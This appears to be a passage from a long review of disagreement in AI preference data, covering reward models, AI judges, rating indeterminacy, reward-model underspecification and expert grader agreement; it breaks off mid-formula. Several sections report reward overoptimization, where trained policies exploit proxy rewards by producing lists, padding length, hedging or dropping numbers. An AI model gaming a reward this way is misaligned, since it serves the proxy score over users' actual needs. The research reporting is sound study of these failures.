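Ordinary reward models strongly favor one response even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings to predict each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and tested it on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides. A policy trained on these rewards would receive almost as much reward for producing the majority's choice on a sharply divided pair as for producing a response that everyone prefers.

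The team also trained models on every annotator's label to predict a mean and a variance for each response. These models treat a pair as divisive when the gap between the means is small relative to the variation. The team tested how often each model ranked a randomly chosen pair that divided annotators as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing would score 0.5. Reward models that give a single number scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The mean-and-variance models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted the whole distribution of five-point scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

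Those scores are too low to reliably identify the pairs that annotators disagree on, but they are evidence that disagreement depends on content. If annotators' mistakes were spread evenly over the data, no model could predict them. But some content may be easier to misjudge, which would also make disagreement predictable.

Language models acting as judges have the same problem. The team's judge, which used the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, declared a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on one and in 73.8% of pairs where they diverged. The rate was 42.6% for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

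The judge also favored certain kinds of response when annotators disagreed. When they disagreed about whether to comply with a risky request, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. Zhang and colleagues then examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Twenty-one of them involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred complying every time. A laboratory that used such a judge as its reference evaluator would conclude that training a model to refuse more often or ask more questions had made it worse, even though many people would prefer the result.

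### How a forced choice hides reasonable alternatives

Most preference datasets record the verdict an annotator chose, but not whether the annotator would have found another verdict equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models how this information is lost.

For each item, a rater has a *stable response set*, which contains every verdict they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Slips can distort it, so the set they actually have in mind may leave out a reasonable verdict or include a mistaken one. If the form allows only one answer, the rater then picks one member of that distorted set. For item $i$, the model is

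$$O_i = F_i(E_i\theta_i^*).$$

- $\theta_i^*$ lists the share of raters who have each possible stable response set. It describes real differences in how people judge the item.
- $E_i$ is the error matrix. Each column stands for a stable set, and its entries give the probabilities that a rater with that set ends up with each possible set after slips.
- $F_i$ is the forced-choice matrix. Each column stands for a set after slips, and its entries give the probabilities that the rater picks each single verdict from it.
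- $O_i$ lists the share of raters who choose each verdict, which is all that a forced-choice dataset can reveal.

An *indeterminate item* is one for which more than one verdict is reasonable under the instructions given. Suppose the possible verdicts on a pair are "A is better" and "B is better". A rater may find only A reasonable, only B, or either. With the three sets in that order, let

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0.1&0.9&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

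This example uses two invented populations of raters. In the split population, everyone finds exactly one of the two verdicts reasonable. In the tolerant population, most people find both reasonable. In either population, raters who find only one verdict reasonable choose the other by mistake 10% of the time, and raters who find both reasonable choose each half the time.

| | Split population | Tolerant population |
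|---|---|---|
| Stable sets: only A / only B / either | 60% / 40% / 0% | 20% / 0% / 80% |
| Sets after slips: only A / only B / either | 58% / 42% / 0% | 18% / 2% / 80% |
| Forced choices: A / B | 58% / 42% | 58% / 42% |

The two populations make identical forced choices, so collecting more of them would not tell the populations apart. Yet 40% of the split population thinks A is the wrong verdict, and a developer who acts on it would go against their considered judgment. Nobody in the tolerant population thinks A is wrong when working carefully.

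Repeat ratings would distinguish raters with firm preferences from tolerant raters, who find either response acceptable, only if the tolerant raters made a new choice each time. A tolerant rater who always breaks ties in favor of the longer response would look like someone who consistently prefers long responses.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no errors, $\theta_i^*$ can be recovered from $O_i$ only if every possible response set has its own answer option. In the example there are two unknown shares, since the third follows from the total, but the forced choices give only one independent number. The solution is *response-set elicitation*, in which raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. A tie option is not a substitute, because a rater can find both verdicts reasonable without thinking the two responses are equally good.

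The model simplifies by assuming that everyone with the same stable set is equally prone to slips, and that everyone picks from a given set with the same probabilities. In practice, some annotators are much less consistent than others, and people plausibly have their own habits for breaking ties.

### Choosing a judge model

AI judges and people may choose differently when they find more than one answer reasonable, which makes forced choices a misleading test of how well a judge represents people. For example, a website might want to filter out any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic. If 80% of raters find either verdict on a comment reasonable but choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, and the other 20% find only "not toxic" reasonable, then a judge that answers "not toxic" matches every human vote but lets through a comment that the filter should block.

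In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of selecting a language model as a judge, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method selects the judge that best matches people's forced choices. Their alternative compares how often people and the judge include each verdict in their response sets. Judges selected by forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. In an example from the paper's code documentation, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked only fourth by the forced-choice method.

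Part of the advantage comes from how the team defines good performance. The team counts an item as toxic when enough raters include "toxic" among the reasonable verdicts, which favors a selection method that uses the same information. A laboratory that only wants to reproduce people's single choices has less reason to change its method. If a dataset contains only forced choices, researchers also have to estimate how often raters would have accepted another verdict. According to the documentation, about 100 ratings collected in both formats are enough for a reasonable estimate.

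In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that raters' mistakes, even at a 30% error rate, usually had less effect on which judge came out best than differences in how people and judges break ties. Mistakes change the human ratings but not the judges' answers, so they often leave the ranking of the judges intact. However, they significantly affected estimates of how common a property such as toxicity is, particularly when raters tended to err in the same direction.

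### Accepting more than one answer

If many annotators are tolerant in this sense, people who choose different responses might still accept the same ones. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI responses to 107 prompts about topics such as governance, religion and language. For each prompt, three randomly assigned participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained why.

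Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of these judgments. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted a response that took a practical corporate view. Two of them also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business communication.

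Selecting one winner per prompt hid most of this overlap. Responses in position A won 57 prompts and those in position C won only 14, but a majority accepted the position A response on 79 prompts and the position C response on 73. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie.

The 79% figure may not reflect a shared view of which responses are good. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each participant had independently had a 65% chance of accepting each response, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, and participants would have accepted more than one response 72% of the time. The observed figures are almost the same, so general permissiveness could explain them.

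Chua and colleagues checked whether participants accepted responses indiscriminately and found no relationship between how many responses a participant accepted and how often those responses had majority support (r = −0.09). But an accepted response needs only one more acceptance to reach a majority, and at a 65% acceptance rate it would get one by chance 88% of the time. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they accepted responses deliberately. For instance, one reason for accepting the second response about Malay was that it explained both sides of the tension.

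The instructions told participants that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more responses. The AI responses also sometimes took similar, cautious positions on sensitive topics, which would make it easy to accept several of them. Participants never chose a favorite, so the study cannot show whether two people with different favorites accept each other's choice. It does show that people often accept several responses when the form allows it.

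Even tolerant annotators may reject some positions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported Bumiputera privileges, which favor Malays and indigenous groups, and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race or religion. People on either side might accept a balanced summary of the debate, but many would presumably reject a response that argued for the other side.

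### The case for treating disagreement as noise

The opposing view is that most disagreement is noise, which better instructions, training and checking can remove. The strongest evidence for it comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for which Liu and colleagues curated 26 million preference pairs. Annotators verified a smaller set under a strict protocol, and language models used those labels as examples for labeling more data. A resulting reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion, scored 70.9, almost matching the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model (71.2). All the new models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response a single reward. Based on its own comparisons, the team attributes the improvement to the quality of the data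 as well as its quantity.

Even the work on diverging preferences offers some support for this view. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices with 66.3% accuracy. Training on every label instead gave 64.8%, and the mean-and-variance model reached 66.4%. Discarding minority votes therefore loses almost nothing if the only goal is to predict the more popular response. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. Discussion also removed most of the disagreement among Stiennon's researchers, though persuasion may have contributed.

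These results show that cleaning preference data is worthwhile, but not that most of the disagreement was error. The benchmarks score a reward model against one preferred answer for each comparison, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that people are divided. Curation also seems to have helped more where there is a fact to check. The 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues scored 10.7 points higher than the earlier 70-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of objective correctness (75.1 versus 64.4), and 6.4 points higher on its companion benchmark of human preferences (70.6 versus 64.2). We would expect this pattern if checking removes mistakes and leaves tastes alone, although a point on one benchmark may not represent the same improvement as a point on the other. During curation, each comparison was also labeled for how objective and how controversial it was, and the annotation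 protocol had different guidelines for different levels of each.

The noise view is most convincing for factual mistakes and lapses of attention, which search engines, code execution and extra votes can reduce. Clearer instructions can also resolve some ambiguity, but an annotator usually can't ask the user what "pretend you are a postgresql server" meant. According to the documentation for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extra context and better definitions reduce indeterminacy but seldom eliminate it for subjective properties such as helpfulness. No study here measured both repeat ratings and response sets on the same pairs, so the exact share of disagreement that is noise is unknown.

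Instructions can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. A rule to prefer the shorter of two adequate answers would settle the necklace pair, and a rule against endorsing physical discipline would settle the pet pair. Agreement would rise only because whoever wrote the rules had made the choice for everyone. If a second laboratory told its annotators to prefer the more detailed answer, both laboratories could report near-perfect agreement even though their annotators would choose different answers.

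## Why equally accurate reward models rank the same outputs differently

Two reward models can learn from the same labels and predict held-out human choices equally well, yet give their highest scores to different responses in a new batch. The labels determine how a reward model should score responses like those in the dataset, but they put few constraints on its scores for other responses.

### What preference data leave open

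A preference dataset contains a tiny sample of the possible responses, and many different scoring rules fit that sample about equally well. Suppose longer summaries in a dataset usually cover more of the original post. A model that rewards length and a model that rewards coverage would make nearly the same predictions on that dataset. They would differ on long, repetitive summaries, which an ordinary policy rarely writes but a policy optimized against the length model would write often.

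This disagreement is a case of *underspecification*, in which a training procedure reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently from one another on other data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to reward models. Optimization makes the problem worse because it moves the policy toward responses that the proxy reward model overrates, which may be unlike anything in the dataset. Held-out pairs don't reveal the problem because they come from the same source as the training pairs.

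Equally accurate models can also disagree on the held-out pairs themselves. If two models each rank 70% of pairs correctly, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to 60%, if their mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of pairs.

### A free constant for each prompt

Since only the gap between two rewards matters in the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged:

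$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

The constant $C(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, and comparisons don't determine it. Two models may therefore give the same response very different scores even when they agree on every comparison.

This matters when someone combines or compares raw scores. In the invented example below, adding 5 to both of Model 2's rewards changes none of its predictions, but it changes which response scores higher if the developer uses the lower of the two models' rewards for each response.

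| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | **1** |
| Model 2 with 5 added | 5 | 6 |
| Lower of the two | **2** | 1 |

Medians have the same problem. Averages don't, because the constants shift the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. The constants also distort correlations that pool scores from many prompts, and they make it meaningless to compare a model's scores for responses to different prompts. They don't affect the order of responses to one prompt, the gap between two of those responses, or a policy's average gain over the starting policy on the same prompts.

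Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards, which pushes the rewards in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", have no free constant.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

To measure underspecification, the team pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

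Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The third scored news summaries for consistency with the article, using labels on individual examples. Depending on model size, average accuracy on held-out data was 66% to 71% for the Reddit summaries, 67% to 69% for helpfulness and 87% to 91% for factual consistency. The standard deviation of accuracy within each group of 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points, so the models were interchangeable by the usual test.

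But they often chose different responses. The table gives the share of prompts on which two of the largest reward models picked the same best response out of n.

| n | Reddit, different pretraining | Reddit, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.1% | 85.9% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 74.6% | 25% |
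| 16 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% |
| 32 | 32.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% | 46.6% | 3.1% |

The first row amounts to a pairwise agreement rate. Across all sizes, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 19% to 22% of pairs. With 16 candidates, they chose different responses more than half the time, because the winner has to beat 15 others and a small difference in scoring is enough to reorder the top few. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed on 55% to 70% of best-of-16 picks, compared with 39% to 45% for models that didn't. Larger models were more accurate, but among models that shared a pretraining run, the larger ones agreed with each other less often than the smaller ones did.

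To check whether the different picks were also worse, the team had the reward models score each other's choices. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, a randomly drawn response had an average reward of 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that picked it, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other runs. The gain measured by models from other runs was about 76% of the gain measured by the picking model, both at n = 64 and at n = 2. Scores from the other runs were still rising at n = 64, so this disagreement is not overoptimization in the sense of a falling reference score.

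Reinforcement learning moves the policy further. During training on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on, most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall may be because a heavily optimized policy tends to write similar summaries, which are hard for any evaluator to rank.

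### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several models should cancel out some of the mistakes. The team built ensembles of five and used a larger T5 reward model, with 11 billion parameters, as the evaluator. On Reddit summaries, when a single large reward model chose the best of 64 responses, its choice beat the starting policy's response on 85.3% of prompts. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%.

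The difference was greater under reinforcement learning. These are the evaluator's average scores for helpfulness policies trained against the smallest reward models:

| KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | Five pretraining seeds, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

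When the penalty fell to 0.05, policies trained against a single model were already getting worse, while those trained against an ensemble of five pretraining seeds were still improving. At 0.025, all three had passed their peak. The ensemble delayed and reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it.

Even these results may be too favorable, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2's judgments also favored the ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

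Every member of an ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training, lists made up roughly 50% of the policy's responses for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for factual errors. In each case, all the members scored the change as an improvement, so combining their scores could not correct it.

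A possible explanation is that the members learned the same rough associations from the same data and extended them in the same direction. For instance, preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and nothing in the data showed where longer stops being better. Disagreement among reward models is a warning that the data did not settle how to rank the outputs, but agreement among models with the same training data is weak evidence that they are right.

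### Leading public reward models

Developers of public reward models rarely use the same pretraining run or dataset, so their models can differ more. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of which ranked in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or word fragment from the model's vocabulary.) That meant about 256,000 answers for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

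The models' raw scores were on different scales. One model's average was −30.4 and another's was 16.6, and the variance ranged from under 0.001 to 12. So the team compared rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of outputs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was positive for every pair of models but varied widely.

Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Most of the vocabulary consists of answers that no sensible policy would give, so a correlation over all of it is only a rough guide to how the models would rank plausible responses.

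In a second test with more natural answers, Christian and colleagues asked the ten reward models which was the greatest of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. The items came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. Tau between two models averaged 0.55, so two models put 22.5% of pairs in opposite orders on average, ignoring ties. This is close to the 19% to 22% for T5 models with different pretraining seeds, although the items are too different for a strict comparison. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

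Tau between a model and the website's visitors averaged only 0.29, equivalent to ordering about 35% of pairs oppositely. The models agreed more with each other than with the visitors. For example, the visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, so the gap does not cleanly measure error. But it is another reason not to treat agreement among reward models as agreement with people.

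### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model and gets some of its preferences from that model. In the 2025 comparison, whether two reward models had the same base model explained 27% of the variance in how similar their rankings were. Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated the cause in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using the same ten models and 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

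Psychologists have compiled lists of words about *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", and *communion*, such as "love" and "family". When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

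The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models, including versions without instruction training, gave these words. To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, the team trained its own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

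With a second dataset, the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it largely disappeared at about 100,000. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. A large gap remained between two public reward models even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves features of the base model.

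These results fit the underspecification account. Few people comparing chatbot answers are choosing between freedom and love, so their choices do little to change the base model's existing leaning. Unlike differences between random seeds, this leaning is systematic, so an ensemble of five Gemma-based reward models could average out the seed differences and still favor communion. A laboratory that treats a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model as equally good references because they have the same benchmark score is using two standards that reflect somewhat different values.

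The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, where accuracy and clarity affect the ranking little compared with values. It is less clear how much the same leanings affect the ranking of two full-length answers to a practical question.

### Equal accuracy and unequal overoptimization

These disagreements would matter less if accuracy predicted how far a proxy could safely be optimized. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using ten reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They flipped a different share of the training labels for each one. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

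For each pairing they measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold model on RewardBench. They then optimized one policy against the proxy and another directly against the gold model, and calculated how much of the achievable gold gain the proxy had delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate proxies were usually better, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different gains.

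A simple model shows what accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho = \sigma_r/\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$, which is the correlation between the two scores. Wen and colleagues express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

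$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \frac{\text{gold gain}}{\text{proxy gain}} = \rho^2$$

At 70% accuracy, 35% of the proxy's apparent gain is real, compared with 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90%. This fraction stays the same as optimization increases, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The best-of-n results from the T5 models look much like this, since a nearly constant share of the gain also appears in other models' scores.

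A turning point therefore needs a different kind of error, one concentrated in the responses that optimization finds. Suppose one response in a thousand is worthless, but a flaw in the proxy gives it the highest possible score. Such responses appear in 0.2% of random pairs, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for an accuracy test of ordinary size to detect. Best-of-10 sampling would include such a response, and therefore choose it, on 1% of prompts, while best-of-1,000 would do so on 63%.

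In best-of-n runs, Wen and colleagues found that the gold score hardly dropped as optimization increased when the gold standard was the model trained on unaltered labels. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score declined for nearly every proxy, even though some of these pairings were about as accurate as pairings with no decline. Whether optimization went too far depended on which of the ten models was the gold standard, and the accuracy figures did not predict the result.

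How informative accuracy is also depends on the test pairs. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the gold ranking and the worse one from lower down. For reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder, it was most informative when the better response came from near the top. Accuracy on one kind of prompt sometimes predicted gains on another poorly. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, delivered gain had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts.

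All ten models shared a base model and drew on the same comparisons, so the experiment leaves out some of the differences between public reward models. In a more realistic check, the team used public reward models to choose the best of 32 responses and had GPT-4o grade the chosen responses. Models with similar RewardBench accuracy again selected responses of varying quality.

### Strict rankings of equally good answers

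Some disagreement arises because reward models almost never give two responses the same score, even when both are equally correct. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won the men's doubles together, so either name is a correct answer. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Cabal higher, while ArmoRM scored Farah higher. That difference was arbitrary, but both models also made the same error, scoring Farah below Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year.

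The paper distinguishes two abilities that ordinary accuracy combines. *Discriminative ability* is how often a model scores a better response above a worse one. *Specificity* is how often it treats equally good responses as tied. The paper measures both on a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark where prompts can have several correct answers, and counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

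| Reward model | Ranks good above bad | Treats equally good as tied |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

Two reward models could always rank better outputs above worse ones and still disagree often. If the two outputs are equally good in 40% of pairs, and each model orders those pairs independently at random, the models will disagree on about 20% of all pairs. Similarly, if four candidates in a batch are tied for best and each model picks among them independently at random, the models will choose the same one only a quarter of the time. Neither kind of disagreement makes the output the user receives any worse.

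Ties can't explain all the disagreement among the T5 models, though. Ensembles won significantly more often than single models, even when the judge was PaLM 2. If the models had disagreed only about equally good responses, averaging their scores would have picked a response no better than a single model's choice.

Arbitrary preferences can also become harmful under optimization, because a policy can learn them. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, only one response followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the two responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on this reward got better at following instructions at first, but then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. The paper's theory assumes that such side preferences are always too small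 to outweigh a real difference in quality, which would rule out this decline, but in the experiment they were evidently large enough to cause it.

The proposed remedy groups responses whose scores are too close to distinguish and gives each group a single reward. It estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model several times with a few of its connections randomly switched off. Grouping raised GRM's specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. Both changes were smaller for Skywork V1, whose specificity rose from 42% to 53% while its discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%.

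The team also compared grouped and raw rewards in 24 reinforcement-learning settings, with three runs in each. Grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in ten settings. The paper reports no significant losses in the rest, although in one setting the average score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a run failed. Scores in that setting varied so much between runs that the drop did not count as significant.

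Grouping also assumes that someone knows which answers are equally good. That is reasonable when the answers are names of Wimbledon winners. But a small difference in score between two essays might be an accident of training or reflect a real preference that many readers share, and a method that removes accidental differences will also remove real ones.

Evidence that fine distinctions are useful can be just as hard to interpret. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried capping rewards, which gives all the highest-scoring responses the same reward. With one method of steering a model's output, the cap reduced the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unsteered model's 2.95. With another, it made almost no difference (3.29 with the cap, 3.26 without). The averages came from the original, uncapped reward model, so losing any arbitrary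 distinctions it made among top responses would still have looked like a loss of quality.

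## How far expert panels of similar standing agree

Using experts instead of crowdworkers removes some mistakes, but it doesn't produce a single gold standard. Physicians, lawyers and other professionals who grade AI outputs typically reach the same verdict 70% to 80% of the time. Trained contractors comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed about 72% of the time. Because the experts' tasks are harder, the similar rates don't show that expertise is worthless. A laboratory with two equally qualified panels should still expect conflicting verdicts.

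### Physicians grading health answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94% of the 29,511 cases had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

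A few unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of this disagreement. Differences in leniency account for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowers the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise specific to a case or an occasion, but this overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences in answer quality that both physicians noticed. Since two graders of the same case disagree 22% of the time, disagreement can account for only about 60% of the variance.

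Physicians disagreed more when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for those questions, 13.4% for questions where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer handles an open medical question well even if they would answer it differently themselves. Clearer, more complete questions would remove some of the disagreement, though these categories explain only about 3% of its variation.

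No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from settled differences of opinion and how much from individual physicians' inconsistency. Two studies of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite suggest that inconsistency could account for a large part. For atypia, a borderline finding, pathologists matched a reference diagnosis 48% of the time, and when they saw the same slide again, they repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time.

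HealthBench left the physicians' split verdicts unresolved. It had GPT-4.1 apply the criteria and compared the results with individual physicians' verdicts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses expert agreement in the same way to evaluate its own AI judges. A judge that passes this test can stand in for a physician as well as another physician could, but the test doesn't show which physician is right when they disagree.

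In the larger *ClinConsensus* study, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two groups of Chinese physicians independently grade answers from 11 models to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The researchers measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of two overlap scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each score is twice the number of criteria to which both groups gave that verdict, divided by the sum of the two groups' counts of that verdict. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2, with a mean of 0.772.

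Zheng and colleagues say that low scores often went to plausible answers that left emergency thresholds or medication limits implicit. The number of physicians grading each model varied, so differences between graders may also have contributed. The two groups also did not have quite equal standing, since 80 of the 90 physicians in the first were residents and all 45 in the second were attending physicians or more senior.

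The benchmark's main scores come from GPT-5.1, which marked 36.9% of these criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The team chose GPT-5.1 partly because its strictness makes the scores conservative.

### Lawyers, financial experts and other professionals

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks for *PRBench*, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance. Each task has 10 to 30 weighted criteria. Two experts then graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks. Their grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813.

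Most of the opportunity for disagreement had already passed, because one expert had written the criteria for each task and a second had reviewed and edited them. OpenAI's o4-mini applies the resulting criteria to produce the benchmark's scores. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant, but endorsing someone else's criterion is much easier than independently choosing the same one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), several clinicians wrote their own criteria for the same cases. The median Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of AI outputs was 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the experiment. Ignoring ties, that means two clinicians' criteria put roughly 21% to 31% of pairs of outputs in opposite orders.

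Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked for an overall comparison instead. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. On 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by models and people, often spending more than an hour on each comparison. A verdict $H$ is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the person's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

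$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

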